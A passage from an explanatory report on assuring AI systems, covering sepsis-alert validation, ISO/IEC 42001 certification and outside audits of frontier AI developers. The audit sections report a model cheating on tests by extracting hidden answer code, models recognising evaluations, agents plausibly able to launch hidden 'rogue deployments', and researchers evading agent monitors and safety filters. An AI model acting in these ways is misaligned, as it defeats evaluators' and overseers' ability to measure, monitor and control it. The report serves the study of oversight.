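| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | not given | not given |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Epic's own figures | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | not given | not given |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

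(Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.)

The second version did better than the first at all four sites, and this time Epic's own figures were about right. But the improvement since 2021 is smaller than comparing the AUCs of 0.63 and 0.89 suggests. About two thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study were by emergency patients whom the hospital sent home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that someone suspects sepsis.

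The usual method may also overstate the model's performance, because it takes each patient's highest score over the whole stay, whereas a nurse sees the scores one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study from Tufts, found an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, or find a way to silence them, for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

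Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether fewer patients died. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. The FDA's current guidance lists sepsis-alarm software among the devices the agency regulates, and in April 2026 it cleared a competing product from Bayesian Health. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News (2026) that clearance is "only the floor". She described years of validation in different hospitals and a programme for monitoring the product after sale, and said every AI tool that affects patient care should face the same scrutiny.

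### What a recall shows

A recall means that the check before sale missed a fault and somebody found it afterwards. The number of recalls therefore depends on the quality of both the check and the later monitoring. Suppose makers submit 100 faulty devices in each of two countries. In the first, the regulator stops 80, and monitoring later exposes half of the remaining 20. In the second, the regulator stops 50, and monitoring exposes a fifth of the remaining 50. Both countries record 10 recalls, but patients are left with 10 faulty devices in the first and 40 in the second.

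A low recall rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. University researchers exposed weaknesses in the first Epic model, but this did not count as a recall, and hospitals could keep using it. Stricter review before sale would not eliminate recalls either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that, of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved during one decade, more than a third later had a serious recall, and no consistent traits could have identified them in advance. These devices are riskier than most AI software, so the finding is of little use for comparing routes to market, but it does support monitoring after sale whichever route a device takes.

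The American system has had trouble with both the approval and the recall of AI medical devices. Former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in the agency's main testing unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. The health department responded that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting. The agency also has a reason not to demand much more before sale, because delay keeps useful devices from patients as well as bad ones. FDA (2026) asked for comments on generative AI devices in August 2026. It spoke of speeding up innovative products and included monitoring after sale among the topics.

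Nobody knows how much harm the FDA's checks have prevented. The databases record neither how often hospitals use each device nor most of the errors it makes, so researchers can't calculate an injury rate. Researchers also can't compare checked devices with unchecked ones because, as in Europe, unchecked devices can't legally be sold. The largest benefit may be that makers abandoned faulty products they expected the FDA to refuse, but there is no record of those products.

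Researchers could get better evidence about individual products. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse after a set time unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Hospitals could introduce a newly cleared device in random order, and researchers could compare patients in hospitals that have it with patients in hospitals still waiting. This would show whether the device helps or harms patients, but not what the FDA's check added. It would also cost more than a test on stored scans, and some small companies with good products might be unable to afford it.

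## Certification to the ISO/IEC 42001 standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations, unlike FDA clearance, which applies to individual products. A certified company has satisfied an outside body that it has policies for managing AI, has put people in charge of the risks, and follows its own procedures. The certificate does not show that any of the company's models is accurate, fair or safe.

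ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Certification is voluntary. IEC (2023) lists the ability to "demonstrate responsible use of AI" among the standard's benefits, but a certificate cannot establish that an organisation uses AI responsibly. European standards bodies have adopted the text, and the Slovenian body, SIST (2026), published its version in May. Adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act.

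### How a company gets certified

If the small company with the CV-ranking tool wants a certificate, it first sets the scope, meaning the products, sites and activities the certificate will cover. ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, has a separate clause on this decision, which the company largely makes itself. The company could include the CV-ranking tool and leave out a chatbot that interviews candidates, even if the chatbot attracted more complaints.

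The company then judges how likely each risk is, how bad it would be and whether it is acceptable. In a separate impact assessment, it considers how the tool could affect individuals, groups and society, such as by rejecting qualified older applicants.

Next, the company chooses controls, which are measures to reduce the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, including keeping logs of what an AI system did and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company may reject controls that don't suit it, but it must explain why in a document called the statement of applicability. It must also audit itself and have its managers review the management system.

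KPMG (2025) describes the two stages of the outside audit in a guide for clients. In stage 1 the auditors read the company's documents, and in stage 2 they check whether the company follows them, mostly by interviewing staff and sampling records. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return every year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a full renewal audit before the certificate expires.

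Suppose the company's own rule is to investigate whenever the impact ratio for women falls below 0.8, and a test in March gives 0.72. If nobody investigated, the auditors should record a fault. But if staff investigated, wrote down their reasons for leaving the tool alone, and had the responsible manager accept the remaining risk, the company has followed its procedure and can keep its certificate. A strict auditor might question the reasons, but the standard doesn't set a figure the tool has to reach.

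### Who checks the certifiers

Any firm can sell certificates, so a buyer needs to know whether the certifier is accredited. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind. The certifier DQS (2026) announced in February that ANAB had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers may not build the systems they certify, and according to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, this independence is what gives a certificate its value.

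Auditors experienced in other fields, such as workplace safety, may not know what to ask about training data. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, therefore adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties the standard addresses. Companies certified before the standard was published, including Amazon's cloud business, obtained their certificates without these additional rules.

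IEC (2025) classes this certification as third-party assessment, although the client chooses and pays the certifier, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform. Accreditation gives some protection, since the accreditor reviews the certifier's files and watches some of its audits. However, the accreditor usually can't repeat the certifier's measurements of a model's behaviour, as a second team did with pollution readings in Gujarat, because the certifier usually hasn't made any.

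### Who holds a certificate

There appears to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces ISO's figures for 16 other management standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January that it had been among the first 100 holders worldwide, which suggests that certificates were rare when BCG got its own. The current number can't be inferred from that announcement.

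Other organisations that announced certificates in 2026 include Bahrain's Council of Representatives, which SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) describes as the first legislature to hold one, and the Saudi standards authority, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026). In August, a partner at KPMG Canada (2026) said that certification had given the firm experience it could share with clients. KPMG sells advice on governing AI, so its certificate is partly an advertisement. Press releases aren't a representative sample, but none of these organisations mainly makes software that decides who gets a job, a loan or treatment.

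In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for company staff; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certificate did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's face analysis software, which had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women in the 2018 retest of gender classifiers.

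Even for Bedrock, many possible failures fall outside the certificate. If a bank uses Bedrock to build an assistant that advises on loans, the assistant is the bank's responsibility. Amazon also doesn't manage how other developers train the models it offers there. In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit with "no findings", which means the auditors found no departure from the standard in what they examined. The four services could still have made harmful errors.

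### What workplace safety certificates achieved

It is unclear whether anyone has yet measured if certified organisations cause less harm with AI. The certificates are recent, and no official body counts AI harms the way governments count injuries at work. The best available evidence is on OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that also required procedures rather than results.

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer workplaces apply for certification (selection) or because certification makes them safer (effect). An invented example shows how researchers try to separate the two. Before certification, one group of workplaces has 50 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, and a similar group that never applies has 60. Some years later, the certified group has 36 and the other has 54. The initial gap of 10 reflects selection. The uncertified group's injury rate fell by 10%,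 so researchers would expect the certified group's rate to fall from 50 to 45 without certification. It fell to 36, which is 20% below 45, and that 20% is the estimated effect.

Viswanathan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for American workplaces, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Besides the 20% reduction in all injuries and illnesses, they estimated a 24% reduction in those that led to a job transfer or restricted work. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, an association of certifiers supplied the certification data. Certifiers stand to gain from a favorable result, but they did not supply the injury figures. Matching also can't account for every difference between workplaces. For example, a newly hired safety manager might both apply for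 the certificate and replace the dangerous machines.

The Danish evidence is less favourable. Dyreborg and colleagues found that almost all of the gap in severe accidents already existed two years before certification. They also found no fall in reportable accidents overall three years after certification, so the rarity of severe accidents is unlikely to explain the result.

In data on 5,147 Spanish companies, by contrast, Heras-Saizarbitoria et al. (2019) found only a loose relationship between certification and accident rates. They also found negative selection, meaning that companies with worse records were more likely to seek the certificate. The certificate was therefore a better sign of a safe supplier in Denmark than in Spain. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, a study of 211 listed American manufacturers, reports improvements in both safety and sales growth after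 certification. The sales growth gives companies a reason to seek a certificate even if it does not improve safety.

These studies are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about a fifth. The effect on AI harms could well be smaller. Employers usually know when their workers are injured, so they can learn from the accidents, and they lose working days and may pay compensation. The maker of a CV-ranking tool rarely hears from the people the tool wrongly rejected, and bears little of the harm.

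### Holding a certificate without changing practice

Some organisations may obtain a certificate and carry on much as before, which researchers call decoupling. In a 2007 study of nine Canadian plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, the management researcher Olivier Boiral found that much of the system was ceremonial. It helped the plants appear to conform but was only weakly connected to daily work. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that an organisation can pass the audits even when much of its system is ceremonial.

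Researchers could look for decoupling in AI companies by asking about procedures and practice separately. Thorsen, Hasle and colleagues (2022) did this in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces that used one set of scales for systematic procedures and another for the content of safety work. A survey of AI developers might ask whether the company holds risk reviews, and then whether a review has ever delayed a launch. The Danish survey relied on self-reports. A company that advertises its certificate would have good reason to exaggerate, so someone would have to check its answers.

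More seriously, the evidence behind a compliance report could be false. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who claimed to be a former client, accused the American start-up Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of companies. Delve sold software that was supposed to use AI to prepare clients for outside audits in days instead of weeks or months. The dispute mainly concerns SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a company's security controls, rather than ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But several clients were AI companies, and both kinds of audit rely heavily on evidence the client supplies.

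Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc., describes the accusations. In December 2025, clients received a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of SOC 2 reports with identical text. The accuser also claimed that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and passed the work to firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that audit conclusions existed before the audited period ended.

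Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors issue the final reports, that clients can choose their own auditor, and that the evidence it was accused of fabricating consisted of standard templates for clients to edit. In April, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign". By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The accusations were unproven when these outlets reported them, and some people suspected that a competitor was behind them.

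The clients' own statements are better evidence, but they support a narrower conclusion. Wispr Flow, which makes AI dictation software, ran an internal audit after the accusations and found gaps "between policy and implementation". Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its materials. In Sherry's account, neither company says that its report was fraudulent. An honest auditor could have missed the gaps at Wispr Flow, since auditors check only a sample of records. But the gaps mean that the company was not fully carrying out its policies, which is the fault this kind of audit is supposed to find.

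Even if Delve's defence is entirely true, and honest reports across the industry share most of their wording, a customer can't tell from a report whether the auditor looked at anything. Convincing paperwork used to take some effort, and a company that produced it had at least thought about its procedures. A language model can now write a risk assessment in minutes, so auditors have more reason to watch staff at work and inspect the systems directly.

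### Certifying a process when the product keeps changing

The best argument for certifying the process is that AI products change faster than anyone can certify them. A developer may replace the model behind its CV-ranking tool several times in a year. A sound procedure for testing each new version would still be useful after a certificate for any one version had gone out of date. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) accordingly presents the standard as a framework for companies developing AI products and as one part of a wider assurance system.

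Certification also requires an organisation to decide who is responsible for each risk. Otherwise, engineers and lawyers may each assume that the other group is checking for discrimination. Even New York's weak hiring audits led some clients to document their AI systems properly for the first time, and preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 requires far more documentation.

The main objection is that a company can follow a good procedure and still choose a bad result. The company sets the scope, decides which risks to accept and can reject a control if it gives a reason. If a manager knowingly accepts an impact ratio of 0.72, an auditor who objects can cite little in the standard to oppose that decision. More frequent audits or better-trained auditors would not change this, because the weakness is in the criteria.

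Process certification therefore makes more sense alongside a product test than in place of one. The FDA's advance authorisation of changes to medical devices combines the two by requiring the maker to specify both the procedure for updating the software and the accuracy each new version must reach. Similarly, an employer buying a CV-ranking tool could require by contract the certificate's exact scope, the statement of applicability and fresh test results whenever the vendor changes the model. Large employers probably have the bargaining power to get all three, but a small firm may get only the certificate.

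## Outside audits of the leading AI developers

A company can hold a certificate for its management system even if no one has tested its models. Outsiders do test the models of the main frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They look mostly for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Most of this testing has so far been voluntary and on the developers' own terms. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but those audits will check whether a developer followed the law and its own safety plan, which doesn't establish whether its models are safe.

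### Short tests before release

The best-known testers are the Berkeley nonprofit METR and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer typically lets them use a nearly finished model over the internet shortly before release. The testers give it tasks and report what it managed to do, and the developer decides whether to release it.

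Testers rarely get much time with a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that developers and testers have published. An AI model did most of the research and a person only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Many developers publish no access time. The last row of the table comes from METR (2026).

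| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days |
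| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, and none of these lasted that long. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time.

More time would not solve every problem. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited written reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that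 described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating, so it was weak evidence of what the model could do without cheating. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Developers have some control over what the public reads. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. The same terms applied when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2. METR judged the model substantially better than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. But METR referred readers who wanted a broader picture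 to a longer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

A test just before release can also come too late, because developers use their best models internally first. METR therefore assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, whether or not a release was near. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but expected sturdier ones to become much more plausible within months.

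### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longer assessment, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities may arrive before a company has safeguards for them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff there. They held around fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

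The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because it also depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the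 current speed-up.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

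The public wording was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, though not false. Testing the model over the internet could not have revealed this, because the difference was between two documents. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

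Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, report that the redactions mattered and list much of what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert reading the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

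### What the tests changed

Some tests have led developers to fix weaknesses. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that testers from AISI and CAISI had found a general way around prototypes of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. The company redesigned the filters instead of just blocking that one method. OpenAI reported the same month that after the release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, CAISI had found two security flaws in it and OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. METR (2026) reports that in 2026 one of its researchers looked for ways to evade the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

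These reports come from the developers and from a tester that depends on their cooperation. They don't show whether the developers' own staff would have found the same flaws soon afterwards without the tests, or whether anyone would have exploited them. No study appears to have measured whether outside assessment of frontier developers has reduced harm.

Such a study may never be possible for catastrophes. Even if outside assessment halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 82% (0.98¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰). Ten uneventful years would be the most likely outcome either way, so a historian could not tell whether the assessments had worked.

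Whether audits detect faults is easier to study than whether they reduce harm. A developer could hide known faults in a model or in its internal records and count how many the auditors found, much as airport security managers send fake weapons through scanners. Auditors who missed most of the planted faults would be unlikely to prevent much harm, though finding them would not show that harm fell.

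### Four levels of assurance

An outside "audit" of a developer can mean three days with one model or three months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how extensive an audit was. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it.

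| Level | Length | Main access | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system over the internet; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Key systems with safeguards removed; samples of training records; internal documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
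| 3 (high) | Several years | The inner workings of all models; training data; all relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; chips and data centres; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

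At level 1 the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model under examination is the one customers use. The second check is meant to catch a company that submits one model and sells another, the equivalent of the breast-implant fraud. At level 3 the auditor can see nearly everything, but the audit still relies on working monitoring and at least one honest auditor. Level 4 audits must be reliable even if the developer tries hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they could one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

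The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, yet overlook an internal version that has no filters and more access to the company's computers. That finding would mislead anyone who applied it to the whole company. It could also become misleading about the chatbot itself if the company later changed it, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

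The January 2026 proposal described level 1 as the peak of current practice. Tests before release usually last days or weeks and involve one model, and some are too short to be a good example of level 1. METR's later work at Anthropic lasted nearly three months and drew on interviews and confidential documents, which are features of level 2. But it examined one kind of risk, while a full level 2 audit would also look more broadly at how the company manages safety.

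Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, partly because nobody can reliably account for all of a large developer's computing power. Suppose a developer's chips could do 100 units of work in a month, and it reports using 60 for training, 35 for serving customers and 2 for maintenance. The other 3 could be an accounting error or a secret training run. To find out which, an auditor would need records that the company could not alter, and level 4 would also require checks on the chips themselves. Anthropic and AISI have tried a tool that lets outsiders run tests without seeing a company's secrets, and without the company seeing the tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

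Another obstacle is that frontier AI has no oversight body that can read the full reports and inspect the audit, as level 3 requires. Level 3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, and METR already works without payment from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading developer, so money is unlikely to be the main reason for staying at level 1.

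### The Illinois audit law

In early July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the requirement applies to developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

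The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A biased hiring model would fall outside this part of the law even if it wrongly rejected many applicants.

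Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. It must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority.

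The audit also checks whether the developer follows its own framework, as the Act requires. But the developer writes that framework and sets its thresholds, much as companies do under the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure in 30% of trials. If the framework calls for extra safeguards only at 50%, the developer can release the model without them and pass the audit. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards, which should discourage absurd thresholds, but the 50% threshold is not necessarily a violation even if the auditor considers it reckless.

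The auditor has much better access than in most voluntary tests. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. An Illinois auditor could therefore compare public and private risk assessments, as METR did at Anthropic. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

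Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The state will therefore start with the same redacted text as the public, although the attorney general could presumably demand more in a lawsuit.

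Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that failing to have the audit done is itself a violation. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue, so a damaging public report is more likely to deter a developer than the fine is. Developers may also be able to follow federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois decides that a federal standard is substantially equivalent.

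### California and other proposals

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises for their expertise in AI risk. The law states that nobody has to hire one to develop or operate an AI system.

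SB 813 is easy to misdescribe because it changed so much before it became law. One early draft would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its product had been certified. Later drafts would have set up a state AI safety commission. The final law does neither. Under it, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary, though it also quotes the law's author, Jerry McNerney, as saying that the law establishes independent evaluations of AI, which could sound like a requirement.

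The companion law regulates the auditors. Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will set up a public register by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not audit their own work, have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

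One of the better provisions requires each audit report to describe what the auditor did not assess and what evidence was missing. The same requirement would have improved New York's hiring audits, many of which gave readers little idea of how unreliable their figures were. To register, an auditor must describe its methods and qualifications, but the state doesn't test its competence first.

Virginia's bill on the subject only provides for a study. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would have the government evaluate frontier models and let it block dangerous ones, and one would put government evaluators inside the companies. None has become law. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadline.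 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge can help an auditor who asks for access, but it doesn't give the auditor a right to it.

### Finding auditors and paying them

Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify for the Illinois audits at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or sufficient independence. The shortage is probably real, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests that it need not last. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk, which are misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as addiction. For five developers, that would come to

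28 × 4 × 5 = 560 person-weeks a year,

or roughly a dozen full-time people. The true number might be several times higher, since some risks take longer to examine and new auditors work more slowly. It would still be small compared with the accounting profession. Money for nonprofit testers is also available. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Independent auditors may be harder to find than skilled ones. The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so even an auditor on a flat fee risks losing next year's contract if its report is harsh. Illinois adopted none of the measures that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common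 pool.

METR avoids the fee problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, but it still needs the company's permission for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Comparable ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

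In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because of a weak survey on how people used the company's models. Anthropic then gave METR more access. This shows that a tester can publish criticism and be invited back, at least by a company that wants a reputation for safety. Under a voluntary system, a developer that cared less about its reputation could choose a more lenient assessor. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

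### Secret evidence and missing standards

Some secrecy is hard to avoid. A full account of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build one, and a competitor could copy a developer's training methods if they were disclosed. Secrecy becomes a problem when the company alone decides what is secret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can't veto METR's findings and may redact only certain categories of sensitive information. But Anthropic still judges whether a passage belongs to one of those categories.

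Financial auditors face a similar problem. They publish an opinion and keep their working papers private, and investors accept this because a regulator can inspect them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report. An independent arbiter could also rule on disputed redactions. Without safeguards like these, readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR, since its most important evidence may be known only to the two organisations.

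The lack of an agreed standard is a more basic problem. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards for checking whether a company followed its procedures, but no accepted method exists for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Two competent testers could disagree about the same model because one supplied better surrounding software and so drew out more of the model's capabilities.

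A standard could take years to arrive, as Europe's experience with the AI Act shows, and early audits may help people write a better one. Meanwhile, an auditor can check specific claims without a universal standard, such as a developer's claim that it tested a model with its safeguards removed. This is a good argument for starting with modest audits, provided nobody presents a successful compliance audit as proof of safety.

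### Who audits the auditors

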